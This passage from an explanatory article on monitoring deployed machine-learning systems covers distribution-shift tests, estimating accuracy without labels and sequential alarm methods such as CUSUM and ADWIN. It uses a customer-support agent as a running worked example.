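Under the usual PSI threshold, the company would ignore the move to 40/30/30, which causes 700 more failures a week, but raise an alarm over the move to 80/10/10, which prevents 1,100. Γ flags both, but it also gives the beneficial change the higher score. A different distance measure wouldn't fix this, because the mix of requests doesn't show which ones the agent handles badly.

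The prompt edit leaves every input measure at zero, as pure concept shift would. None of the monitors uses outcomes, so none of them changed when Solozobov altered only the outcomes in the loan data.

### What experiments on images and tables found

The best-known comparison of these methods is *Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019). They simulated ten kinds of shift in two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs of objects. For example, they added noise, rotated images, removed examples of one class and made small changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of the shift, the share of images affected and the number of new images (from 10 to 10,000). For each case they tried several representations of the images, including the raw pixels, compressed versions and a classifier's probabilities for each class.

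Running a KS test on each of the classifier's output probabilities, with a Bonferroni correction, worked best overall. It detected 47% of the simulated shifts with 100 new images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The best MMD variant detected 61% with 1,000 images. A classifier trained to tell the old images from the new detected only 21% with 100 images, but 51% with 1,000. Anyone who already runs a classifier can therefore use its outputs to monitor drift with almost no extra computation.

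Small shifts were much harder to find. Even with 10,000 images, the best method detected only 54% of them. Some of the changes it did detect were harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of the digit collection, which researchers had assumed were random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, but the difference did not hurt the classifier.

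Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested the approach on a real shift, the arrival of COVID-19. They used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario and a model for detecting 14 abnormalities. They applied MMD to a compressed version of each image, to the model's outputs and to the two combined. The combined test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and, after a delay, the end of the first wave. Meanwhile, the model's AUROC, the chance that it scores an X-ray with an abnormality higher than one without, barely changed.

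Kore and colleagues conclude, correctly, that performance is a poor proxy for drift, but the stable AUROC may also mean that the shift did little harm on average. It is hard to be certain because the labels used to measure performance came from software that read radiologists' reports, and a pandemic can change those reports too. Scores for individual abnormalities also changed more than the overall average in some of the simulated shifts.

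Their better argument for watching inputs is that fixed sampling quotas can hide a drop in performance. If a hospital checks the model on a fixed quota of men and women and the patient population then changes, the measured performance will stay the same even if the true performance falls. A drift test would show the hospital that its quotas need to change.

The combined test's sensitivity varied widely across simulated changes to the patient population. With 4,000 images in each window, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it did not detect an increase in patients over 65 until that increase reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. With 500 images, the test missed every increase they tried in the share of men, up to 50%. A small clinic might therefore have to wait months to collect enough images for a useful test.

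More recent work has clarified why alarms and losses of accuracy so often occur separately. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the internal representation of an X-ray classifier in directions that don't affect its final layer, so every output stayed the same to within rounding error. MMD still raised an alarm in all six trials when applied to the representation, but in none when applied to the outputs.

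They also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring and dimming them. Across two classifiers, the representation test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. Testing only outputs would avoid many irrelevant alarms, but neither test can replace the other. Badea and colleagues shifted the outputs of two further models in six ways. The representation test missed all six shifts, while the output test caught the four larger ones. The image changes were artificial, so the percentages would probably differ in a hospital.

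In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) compared five drift tests on a 137.5-million-row table of business data from Trendyol, the Turkish online retailer where most of them work. They created an artificial target value for each row, injected drift by altering some of these values, and ran the tests on the target and the other columns together. An approximate version of MMD detected 80.4% of the strong drifts with a false alarm rate of 3.2%.

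The KS test with a Bonferroni correction, which had done so well on images, raised an alarm every time, with or without drift. The alarms came from a few columns that resembled ID numbers, whose values differed between the windows because of how the researchers had drawn the two samples. This result reflects the choice of columns more than the KS test itself, and anyone who monitors a table should remove such columns first. Even the two best tests were unreliable when the injected drift altered fewer than 0.6% of the target values.

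### Testing text

A support request has no columns, so the company must first turn it into numbers. One way is an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The company can embed 1,000 requests from each window and compare the samples using MMD or a classifier. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the classifier test on machine learning papers from different subject areas. With 138 to 394 held-out papers, it detected the difference between areas in every trial and almost never raised a false alarm when both samples came from the same area.

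*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) instead pools a reference sample with a second sample and counts how many reference texts have another reference text as their nearest neighbour. An unusually high count means the samples differ. The method did about as well as kernel tests, but the researchers tried it on detecting hallucinations and machine-written text, not on live traffic.

The choice of representation can reverse the result. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares how much human and language-model writing drifts over time. The human writing drifted more in about 68% to 80% of matched pairs when measured by embeddings and emotion, but in only 22% to 26% when measured by TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. Both results can be correct, since writers can change their subject without changing much of their vocabulary, or the reverse.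 A company should therefore choose a representation that suits the kind of change it wants to detect. It should also keep the embedding model fixed, because an upgrade would change every embedding and look like a large shift. Embeddings may also miss small but important details, such as whether a customer is asking about a 14-day or a 30-day refund period.

Topics are easier to interpret. A classifier can assign each request to a topic such as "refund" or "delivery", with a category for requests that fit none of them, and the company can compare the shares. Growth in the last category is often the earliest sign of a new kind of request. Topics have no natural order, so the right test is the chi-squared test, which compares the observed count O in each group and window with the count E that would be expected if the windows had the same shares:

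X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The same test works for features of the agent's replies, such as whether it refused a request. Suppose refusals rise from 400 to 600 in 20,000 tasks, or from 2% to 3%. That 50% increase is worth investigating, and both of the more popular measures would miss it. The PSI is only 0.004, and the 1-point gap is below the KS threshold of 1.4 points. But X² is about 41, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at 5%.

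Reply length, language and the number of tool calls are also easy to track. These features can change because the requests changed or because the agent did, so it helps to compare replies within each topic. If refusals have risen in every topic, a different mix of topics can't fully explain the increase.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) combines input and output tests for a language model that chooses among listed options. It measures how far each new input's embedding lies from a pool of reference inputs, and runs a chi-squared test on the model's latest 50 decisions. It sets the alarm thresholds by simulation so that, even with repeated testing, at most 5% of streams without a shift trigger an alarm.

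The largest study of shifts in real prompts is *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026). They built 192 pairs of datasets from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with OpenAI models. The datasets in each pair differed in time, user group or location. They measured the difference with MAUVE, an embedding-based score that is close to 1 for similar collections of text and close to 0 for very different ones. The score averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts but only 0.05 between locations such as California and Tokyo.

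They then fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts from one setting and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o judged whether each model's answers were better than those of the same base model fine-tuned on data from the test setting. On average, the mismatched model lost 73% of the comparisons, and 88% when the prompts came from a different group of users.

A loss rate doesn't measure how much worse the answers were, so these losses don't necessarily show the large drops in performance that Seegmiller and Preum describe. A model whose answers are always slightly worse could lose nearly every comparison and still satisfy most customers. The results are most relevant to companies that fine-tune small models on their own users' prompts. A company that rents a large general-purpose model can't assume the same shift in prompts would reduce its model's performance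 as much.

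## Estimating performance without correct answers

After a drift test raises an alarm, a company still has to find out how often its system is now wrong. Verified answers can take a long time to arrive. Solozobov gives delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud decisions and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. In the meantime, several methods estimate performance from unlabelled data, meaning inputs and outputs without verified answers. Each depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same.

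### Why an assumption is unavoidable

Suppose 2,000 of the support agent's 20,000 weekly tasks are questions about how long customers have to return an item. The agent replies "30 days" and is right in 90% of these tasks. The company then cuts the return period to 14 days but forgets to update the help pages. Customers send the same questions and the agent gives the same answers with the same confidence, but 1,800 answers a week that used to be right are now wrong. The overall success rate drops from 80% to 71%.

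The requests, answers and confidence scores are the same as they would have been under the old policy, so any method that uses only these records gives the same estimate whether or not the policy has changed. An estimate of 80% is 9 points too high if the policy has changed. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error, 75.5%, is off by 4.5 points either way. Collecting more records doesn't help, because none of them reflects the change. Customers may eventually complain about refused refunds, but by then many of them will have received the wrong answer.

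Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this argument. Even someone who knows the old distribution of inputs and right answers exactly, as well as the new distribution of inputs, can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs only if a further assumption determines the new P(y | x), the chance that each answer is right for each input. Covariate shift and label shift are two such assumptions.

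### Covariate shift: reweighting old results

Under covariate shift, old results remain a valid guide to new cases with the same inputs. Importance weighting adjusts for how common each input has become by giving each old case a weight:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

estimated success rate = average over old cases of w(x) × (1 if the output was right, 0 if wrong)

When the support agent's mix of simple, medium and hard requests moves from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30, the weights are 0.8, 1 and 1.5. The estimate is

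0.50 × 0.8 × 90% + 0.30 × 1 × 80% + 0.20 × 1.5 × 55% = 76.5%

which is the true new rate, and the company needed no new labels to find it.

Importance weighting can't estimate performance on inputs that never appeared in the old data. If 5% of requests concern a product launched last week, there are no old cases to reweight, and the overall success rate could be anywhere within a 5-point range. Estimates also become less precise when rare inputs become common. If one type of request grows from 1% to 20% of traffic, each old case of that type counts 20 times, and a sample of 3,000 old tasks is only about as informative as 650 fresh ones.

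Real requests are long messages that don't come sorted into three types, so the company has to estimate the weights. It can reuse the classifier from a classifier two-sample test. If the two windows are the same size and the classifier gives a request a probability c of being new, the request's weight is c / (1 − c). Lipton and colleagues warn that weights from logistic regression, a common choice of classifier, aren't guaranteed to be correct. Weights based on a few broad types are more stable, but they assume that this month's hard requests are no harder than last month's.

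The weighted results must also come from the current system. The faulty prompt edit from the earlier example doesn't change the mix of requests, so every weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 80% even though the agent has got worse. To avoid this, the company can run the edited agent on the old tasks and weight those results instead.

### Label shift: working back from the outputs

Suppose the support company also has a classifier that flags fraudulent refund claims. It flags 90% of fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and 10% of honest ones (its false positive rate). It used to flag 18% of all claims, and now it flags 26%.

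Under label shift, the classifier should still flag 90% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones, because both kinds look the same as before. If π is the true share of fraudulent claims,

flagged share = 0.90π + 0.10(1 − π)

π = (flagged share − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10)

A flagged share of 18% gives a fraud rate π of 10%, and a flagged share of 26% gives a π of 20%. The fraud rate has doubled, although the flagged share has risen by less than half.

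Lipton and colleagues call this method black-box shift estimation because it uses only the classifier's outputs and its known error rates. The formula is the same as the Rogan-Gladen correction applied to an LLM judge. Epidemiologists used a similar estimator in 1966.

The estimate also shows that the frauds the classifier misses have doubled from 1% to 2% of all claims. A company that tracks only accuracy would not notice, because the classifier is still right about 90% of fraudulent claims and 90% of honest ones, so its accuracy is still 90%.

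With more than two categories, the single equation becomes a set of equations. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entries give the share of cases from each true category that the classifier assigns to each predicted category. If μ lists the shares of the new predictions and π lists the true shares,

μ = Cπ, so π = C⁻¹μ

Every category must appear in the old labelled data, and C must have an inverse, which it won't if the classifier can't distinguish some of the categories. The classifier may be biased or often wrong, as long as the company knows its error rates.

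A weak classifier makes the estimate imprecise. In the fraud example, dividing by 0.80 turns a 1-point error in the flagged share into a 1.25-point error in π. With a sensitivity of 55% and a false positive rate of 45%, the same error becomes 10 points. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) notes that inverting the confusion matrix can also amplify small errors in the matrix itself. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) discusses an alternative that treats the classifier's probabilities as the true ones and finds the most likely shares, but when applied naively, this method does worse than black-box shift estimation.

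A wrong assumption can do more damage than imprecision. Suppose the rise from 18% to 26% was due to covariate shift, and that flagged and unflagged claims each had the same make-up as before. A flagged claim would still have a 50% chance of being fraudulent, and an unflagged one a 1.2% chance. The same 26% would then lead to different conclusions:

| | If label shift | If covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
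| Fraudulent share of all claims | 20% | 13.9% |
| Classifier's accuracy | 90% | 86.1% |
| Fraudulent share of flagged claims | 69% | 50% |

Garg and colleagues prove the same point for two overlapping bell curves, where any method that correctly estimates the error under one assumption gets it wrong under the other.

Some failures of the label-shift assumption are detectable. If the classifier flagged only 5% of a large number of claims, the formula would give a negative share of fraud, which would mean that either the error rates are wrong or something besides the proportions has changed. Lipton and colleagues also suggest reweighting the old claims to match the estimated new proportions, then comparing them with the new claims using a test such as MMD. A large difference rules out pure label shift, but the test can't confirm it, because it would miss a change like the new refund policy,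 which leaves the inputs as they were.

Their experiments provide little evidence of how often the assumption holds in practice. They created label shift artificially by resampling collections of handwritten digits and small photographs, which guaranteed that the assumption was true.

### Using the model's confidence

Most classifiers give each category a probability, and the highest is the model's confidence. If confidence were always accurate, its average would equal the share of correct predictions. But confidence that is accurate on a classifier's original data is often inaccurate on new data.

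Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), estimates accuracy as the share of new cases with confidence above a threshold. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 old cases with known answers. An analyst sets the threshold so that 100 of these cases fall below it, to match the 100 errors. If the threshold is 0.62 and 14% of new cases fall below it, the estimated accuracy on the new data is 86%. A variant replaces confidence with negative entropy, which is high when the classifier puts most of its probability on one category.

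The 100 cases below the threshold may not be the same 100 that the classifier got wrong, because some confident predictions are wrong and some unconfident ones are right. On the old data these two groups are the same size, and ATC is accurate on new data only if they remain so. Garg and colleagues prove that this happens in a simple artificial problem, but also show that changing the range of one feature in that problem can make ATC overestimate accuracy.

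The tests of ATC mainly used image classifiers. With the entropy variant and recalibrated probabilities, its accuracy estimates for new versions of ImageNet, a large photo collection, were wrong by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for the average confidence method. On artificially corrupted small photographs, the average error was 3.9 points, compared with 11.9. ATC did much worse when the new images showed subtypes of a category that were absent from training. Its average error on four such collections ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, although the other methods did even worse.

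The support company wants to detect a 3-point fall. An estimate with a typical error of 4 points can't do that reliably, but it might reveal a much larger fall months before verified outcomes arrive.

### Disagreement among equally good models

Many models can fit the same training data equally well. If they all make the same prediction on a new case, the training data probably contain enough information to determine the answer. If their predictions differ, at least one model is wrong, and it may be the deployed one.

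Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called Detectron. It starts with a deployed classifier, its training data and a small sample of new cases:

1. Train another classifier of the same type to fit the training data but to differ from the deployed one on the new cases. Disagreeing on every new case counts for less than getting a single training case right.
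2. Set aside the cases on which the two disagree and train another classifier on the rest, up to a total of five.
3. Calculate the share of new cases on which any of these classifiers disagreed with the deployed one.
4. Repeat the procedure on 100 random samples of the same size from the original distribution. Raise an alarm if disagreement on the new cases exceeds 95% of these results.

A more sensitive version compares the entropy of the classifiers' averaged probabilities instead of the disagreement rate. Detectron needs far fewer cases than the tests in the previous section. With 50 new cases from a dataset of photographs, the entropy version detected the shift 92% of the time. A KS test on the classifier's outputs, the best method in Rabanser and colleagues' comparison, detected it 12% of the time. All three shifts that Ginsberg and colleagues tested lowered accuracy, so these detection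 rates don't show how often Detectron would flag a harmless shift.

Detectron's main practical drawback is that the company has to keep the training data and train new models for each test. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that avoids this. D3M uses a neural network whose final layer produces a probability distribution over the scores for each category, instead of one fixed set of scores. It can sample from these distributions to generate many alternative sets of predictions without further training.

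Nguyen and colleagues calibrate the alarm using 1,000 samples of old cases. For each sample, they draw 5,000 alternative sets of predictions and record the highest rate of disagreement with the network's average prediction. After deployment, D3M performs the same calculation on new cases and raises an alarm if the result is above the 90th percentile of the recorded rates.

Both papers used three public datasets: records of heart disease patients from different hospitals, photographs of everyday objects that researchers had collected a second time, and slides of lymph-node tissue from different hospitals. The table shows how often each method detected the shift. Detectron's results are for its entropy version.

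| Data | Method | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases | 100 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Detectron | 45% | 88% | 100% | – | – |
| | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| Photographs | Detectron | 35% | 56% | 92% | – | – |
| | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Tissue slides | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The comparison's setup favors D3M. Ginsberg and colleagues set a false positive rate of 5%, while Nguyen and colleagues allowed 10%, which would mean about five false alarms a year with weekly tests. Nguyen and colleagues also discarded runs whose false positive rate on unshifted data was 10% or more. They chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the same shifts shown in the table, which a company can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. Even so, D3M's results varied widely between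 runs. With 50 heart disease cases, the detection rate averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a more realistic test on data from more than 200,000 patients in seven hospitals, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. When they trained it on data from before 2018 and tested it on later half-years, its performance barely fell, and D3M had a small false positive rate with the threshold set at 5%. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added growing numbers of patients over 85 to the test data. Performance fell clearly, and D3M raised alarms, but so did all the other methods they tried. The case for D3M over simpler drift tests is therefore that it raises fewer unnecessary alarms.

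Nguyen and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee, but only for an idealised version of D3M that handles just two categories and can search every model that fits the training data well. The real version samples a limited number of alternatives. The guarantee also assumes that the right answer to each input has not changed, which excludes the refund example. If the alternative models disagree with the deployed one on old data at least as much as on new data, D3M may miss a harmful shift however many cases it examines.

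Disagreement between two models is also an imperfect sign of lost accuracy, because the deployed one may be right. Nguyen and colleagues' condition for ruling this out requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. That distance is the largest possible change in the probability of any event, so the rate can't rise by more than the distance itself, and the condition can't hold for any real shift in the inputs. A D3M alarm is a good reason to check some answers, but it doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen.

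### Free text, agents and a few fresh labels

The evidence for these methods comes almost entirely from classifiers. Garg et al. included two text datasets, in which a small language model classified product reviews and online comments. ATC's average error was about 1.6 points on the reviews and 7 on the comments. Ginsberg et al. and Nguyen et al. used only images and tables. None of these experiments involved free-text answers or agents, so we can't infer from them how well the methods would work on the support agent.

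Importance weighting carries over most easily because it needs only a record of which old tasks succeeded. Black-box shift estimation needs a fixed list of categories, so it suits decisions such as whether to grant a refund or transfer a customer to a person. Confidence is harder to use because a reply's word probabilities measure how likely the wording is, not whether a fact such as the refund period is correct. A company could apply ATC's threshold to an LLM judge's score instead, but would have to test this first.

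Disagreement is also harder to define for text, because two replies can use different words and mean the same thing. Agents can agree and still be wrong. If several agents read the same outdated help page, they will all tell customers that they have 30 days. Solozobov lists this as a general limitation of comparing models, since the comparison can't reveal a decline that affects all of them in the same way.

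A few fresh labels can answer questions that no amount of unlabelled data can. A random sample of 100 support tasks would contain about ten questions about the refund period. If the agent were still right on 90% of such questions, the chance that five checked answers would all be wrong would be 1 in 100,000. The people checking the answers need to use the current policy, because the outdated help pages would lead them to mark every wrong answer as right.

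Labels can also show which kind of shift has occurred. In the fraud example, the company could investigate 100 randomly chosen flagged claims. It would expect to find about 69 frauds under label shift and 50 under covariate shift, a difference of nearly four standard errors. It would then know which estimate of accuracy to believe, without waiting months for the outcomes of the other claims.

The weekly human checks can also test a label-free estimate. If the estimate differs from the human results by more than chance can explain, the assumption behind it has probably failed. Label-free methods can in turn help the company choose which requests to check, by identifying those that are unfamiliar or on which models disagree. Prediction-powered inference can still use these extra checks if the company records each request's chance of being selected.

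## Raising an alarm while data keep arriving

The support company's 3,000 weekly checks arrive at about 430 a day. If the company tests for a decline only on Sundays, a fault that starts on Monday can affect nearly 20,000 tasks before anyone looks at the numbers. Daily tests would find the fault sooner, but an ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% false alarm rate only if the company runs it once.

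### Why daily tests raise too many alarms

Suppose that every evening the company tests all its results so far against the 80% baseline, and nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm is 5% after one test, about 14% after 5, 19% after 10 and 25% after 20. If each test uses only that day's results, the chance after 20 tests is 64%, the same as for twenty independent segments. Either way, a company that tests for long enough is almost certain to get a false alarm. People who stop an A/B test as soon as it looks significant have the same problem.

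In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) used simulated data to test an ordinary lower confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. It was wrong that often when they checked it once per stream. But when they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of streams in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

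One remedy is to divide the 5% among the looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried a schedule in which each look's share is inversely proportional to the square of its number, so the first look gets 3.0% and the twentieth gets 0.008%. This keeps the total below 5%, but it doesn't account for the data the looks share, and the resulting bounds were looser than those from methods designed for continuous monitoring.

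Those methods limit false alarms in one of two ways. Some set a lifetime limit, which caps the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm. Others require a long average run length, which is the average number of tasks before a false alarm, so false alarms can still happen but are rare.

### A test that works like a bet

Imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that the support agent fails on 20% of its tasks. The gambler starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.15 after each failure and by 0.9625 after each success. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is

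0.20 × 1.15 + 0.80 × 0.9625 = 1

so the gambler can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that a score that is never negative and never expected to grow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. If the company raises an alarm when the score reaches 20, its lifetime false alarm probability is therefore at most 5%, even if it checks the score after every task. Statisticians call a score of this kind an e-process.

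The multipliers suit a rise in failures from 20% to 23%, because 1.15 is 23/20 and 0.9625 is 77/80. After such a rise, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

0.23 × ln 1.15 + 0.77 × ln 0.9625 ≈ 0.0027

per task. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 1,100 checked tasks on average if the change happens at the start. A single ordinary test would need about 1,440 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the same change.

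The guarantee depends on the baseline. If the true failure rate has always been 21% rather than 20%, the score is expected to grow even though nothing has changed. The company can allow for this by betting against a rate of 21%, but detecting a rise to 23% then takes about 2,500 tasks.

A bigger problem is that the score shrinks while the agent works well. Its logarithm falls by about 7.9 in a normal week, and if the agent's performance then declines, the score has to regain that loss before it can trigger the alarm. If failures rise to 23% after one normal week, the alarm takes about 4,000 tasks instead of 1,100. After 20 normal weeks, it takes nearly 60,000.

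### CUSUM: restarting the score

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids this by restarting the score at 1 whenever it falls below 1. With logarithms, the update after each task is

S = max(0, previous S + ln 1.15 after a failure, or + ln 0.9625 after a success)

The company raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. The score can now reach any threshold eventually, so there is no lifetime limit on false alarms, only an average time between them. The usual approximation for h = 5 is

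tasks per false alarm ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) / 0.0026 ≈ 54,000

detection delay ≈ (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ) / 0.0027 ≈ 1,500 tasks

where 0.0026 is the average fall in the logarithm per task before the change and 0.0027 is the average rise after it.

At 3,000 checks a week, 54,000 tasks take 18 weeks, so the company would have about three false alarms a year. Its earlier rule, which raises an alarm when the weekly success rate falls below 78.8%, gives false alarms about as often. But that rule needs a full week of results, whereas CUSUM detects the fall to 77% in about half a week.

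The table shows the average number of checked tasks before an alarm for falls of different sizes, using the same multipliers throughout.

| True success rate | Betting test, change at the start | Betting test, change after one normal week | CUSUM, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (no change) | At most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm | The same | 54,000 |
| 79% | May never raise an alarm | May never raise an alarm | 8,800 |
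| 77% | 1,100 | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| 70% | 200 | 700 | 320 |

A lifetime limit on false alarms best suits a trial release lasting a few days or weeks. For a service that runs for years, I think CUSUM is the better default, because a few false alarms a year do less harm than a monitor that takes longer to detect a problem the longer the service has run well.

The 54,000 is an approximation that assumes independent tasks and a known baseline. Without the approximation, statisticians can prove only a much weaker guarantee. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new betting test at every task and raising an alarm when any of them reaches the threshold. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 result by Lorden that, if each test has a lifetime false alarm probability of δ, the average run length of such a procedure is at least 1/δ. With h = 5, that guarantees an average of only 148 tasks. To guarantee 54,000,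 the company would have to raise h to 10.9 and accept a delay of about 3,600 tasks.

### ADWIN: letting the data choose the window

The company designed its CUSUM score for a particular baseline and a particular decline. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, needs neither. Bifet and Gavaldà published it in 2007. It keeps a window of recent results and, as new ones arrive, tries many ways of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

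ε = √[½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ)]

where n = n₀ + n₁, it discards the oldest results and reports a change.

This threshold is cautious. With 3,000 results in each part and δ = 5%, the averages must differ by 6.6 percentage points. After 20 normal weeks, ADWIN would need about 10,000 checks to detect a fall from 80% to 77%, compared with 1,500 for CUSUM. ADWIN's δ limits the chance of a false cut at each step, not over the monitor's lifetime. Once ADWIN has discarded the old results, it compares new ones only with the lower success rate, so the company should still compare the current rate with its fixed baseline.

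*Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that early detectors of this type rely on correct answers, which are usually unavailable when an alarm might be needed. A company can instead run ADWIN on an LLM judge's scores, as long as it also monitors the judge.

### Confidence sequences and the running average

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of wider intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so it stays valid however often someone checks the data.

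Podkopaev and Ramdas used this to build a monitor for any measure of error with a fixed range, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. They compute an upper bound on the error rate from labelled data gathered before release, then update a lower bound on the average error rate since release. The monitor raises an alarm when

lower bound since release > upper bound before release + tolerance

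The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the two bounds. This holds for any kind of shift, even if the data keep changing after release, as long as the results are independent.

One experiment trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on altered ones, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only moving the digits within the image consistently did enough harm to trigger the alarm, although to a person it looks like the mildest alteration. In another experiment, a classifier returned a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the monitor tracked how often the set omitted the right one. Only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently triggered an alarm. The drift tests described earlier can't distinguish changes that do this much harm from those that don't.

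The weakness of the method is that it tests the average since release. If the support agent succeeds on 80% of tasks for 20 weeks and on 70% in the next, its average is

(20 × 80% + 70%) / 21 = 79.5%

which looks like a trivial decline. The agent would have to stay at 70% for nine weeks before the average fell below 77%, even with no allowance for chance. CUSUM would raise an alarm after about 320 checks, in less than a day. The company could restart the average at each release, but each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm.

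### Betting on the current failure rate

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current error rate instead of the average since release. Their score is a product of bets,

M = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × (1 + λ₂(z₂ − ε)) × …

where z is the loss on each task (1 for a failure and 0 for a success), ε is the highest acceptable error rate and λ is the size of the bet. With ε = 0.20 and λ = 0.1875, this gives the multipliers 1.15 and 0.9625 from the worked example. The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/δ, and the probability that it ever does so while the error rate stays acceptable is at most δ.

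Timans and colleagues also vary the bet, setting it from the average and variance of recent results. It grows when failures are well above ε and drops to zero when they are below it. A zero bet leaves the score unchanged, which reduces the losses during good periods but doesn't remove them, because recent results can exceed ε by chance. Their analysis gives a worst-case delay that grows with the time before the shift.

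They tried the method on photographs of objects mixed with a growing share of house numbers, on satellite images from successive years, and on records from a ship's turbine as its compressor wore out. In each case they monitored many settings of a model's decision threshold, with an acceptable error rate of 10% and a false alarm limit of 10% for each setting. Their score had the shortest delays of the methods that kept false alarms under control. A plain running average was often faster but raised too many false alarms. This result counts against alarms based on raw averages, but not against Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which adds a margin for chance.

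Larger declines are easier to detect with any of these methods. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves for its own method that the expected detection delay is shorter when error increases more.

### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale tests a broader claim, that the data come in no particular order. For each new case, the monitor calculates a score for how well it fits, such as how close the model's prediction was to the truth, and ranks that score among all those so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. A gambler who bets that new cases will rank unusually low can expect to profit only if the data have changed, and Ville's inequality again limits the chance of a false alarm.

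Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this approach on a simulated classification problem in which one class grew from 25% to 75% of cases and accuracy fell by more than 10 points. When the shift was present from the first case, the martingale couldn't detect it because it had no earlier data to compare with. Even when 100 normal cases came first, it detected the shift in only a small fraction of 50 runs. It responded in much the same way to slow harmful drift and slow harmless drift. Evidence of a change can also fade once the new data become the majority.

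These results come from researchers who were proposing a competing method and who used one of the simpler betting strategies. But the main limitation doesn't depend on the strategy, because the test is designed to detect any change in the data and has no setting for how much harm is acceptable.

*WATCH* (Prinster and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach with weighted conformal martingales. According to *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026), the weights let a system adapt after deployment and help people analyse why its performance has declined.

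### Monitoring with few labels or none

All the tests so far use a verified result for every task they count. Prediction-powered inference needs fewer verified results, but its usual intervals are valid only if the data are checked once. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for continuous monitoring. A second model supplies the extra labels, and the corrected estimate from each step goes into a confidence sequence. The guarantee on false alarms holds however poor the second model is, provided that the weight on its labels depends only on earlier data.

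In the main experiments, each step had one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model on question-answering tests and introduced harder questions at step 200. The average error rate since the start passed the acceptable level at step 280. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which used only the true labels, raised an alarm at about step 530, and the new method raised one at about step 500. With GPT-4.1 as the second model and an adjustable weight, the new method's alarm came at step 450 on average, which cut the delay after step 280 by about a third. With the weakest second model and a fixed weight, the average was step 528, which was hardly any improvement.

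In the image experiment, the error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the method with only true labels at about step 800, while a method with no labels never raised one. The default lifetime false alarm limit was 25%, far looser than the usual 5%, and a stricter limit would likely mean longer delays. The new method also tests average performance since release, so it can miss a late decline.

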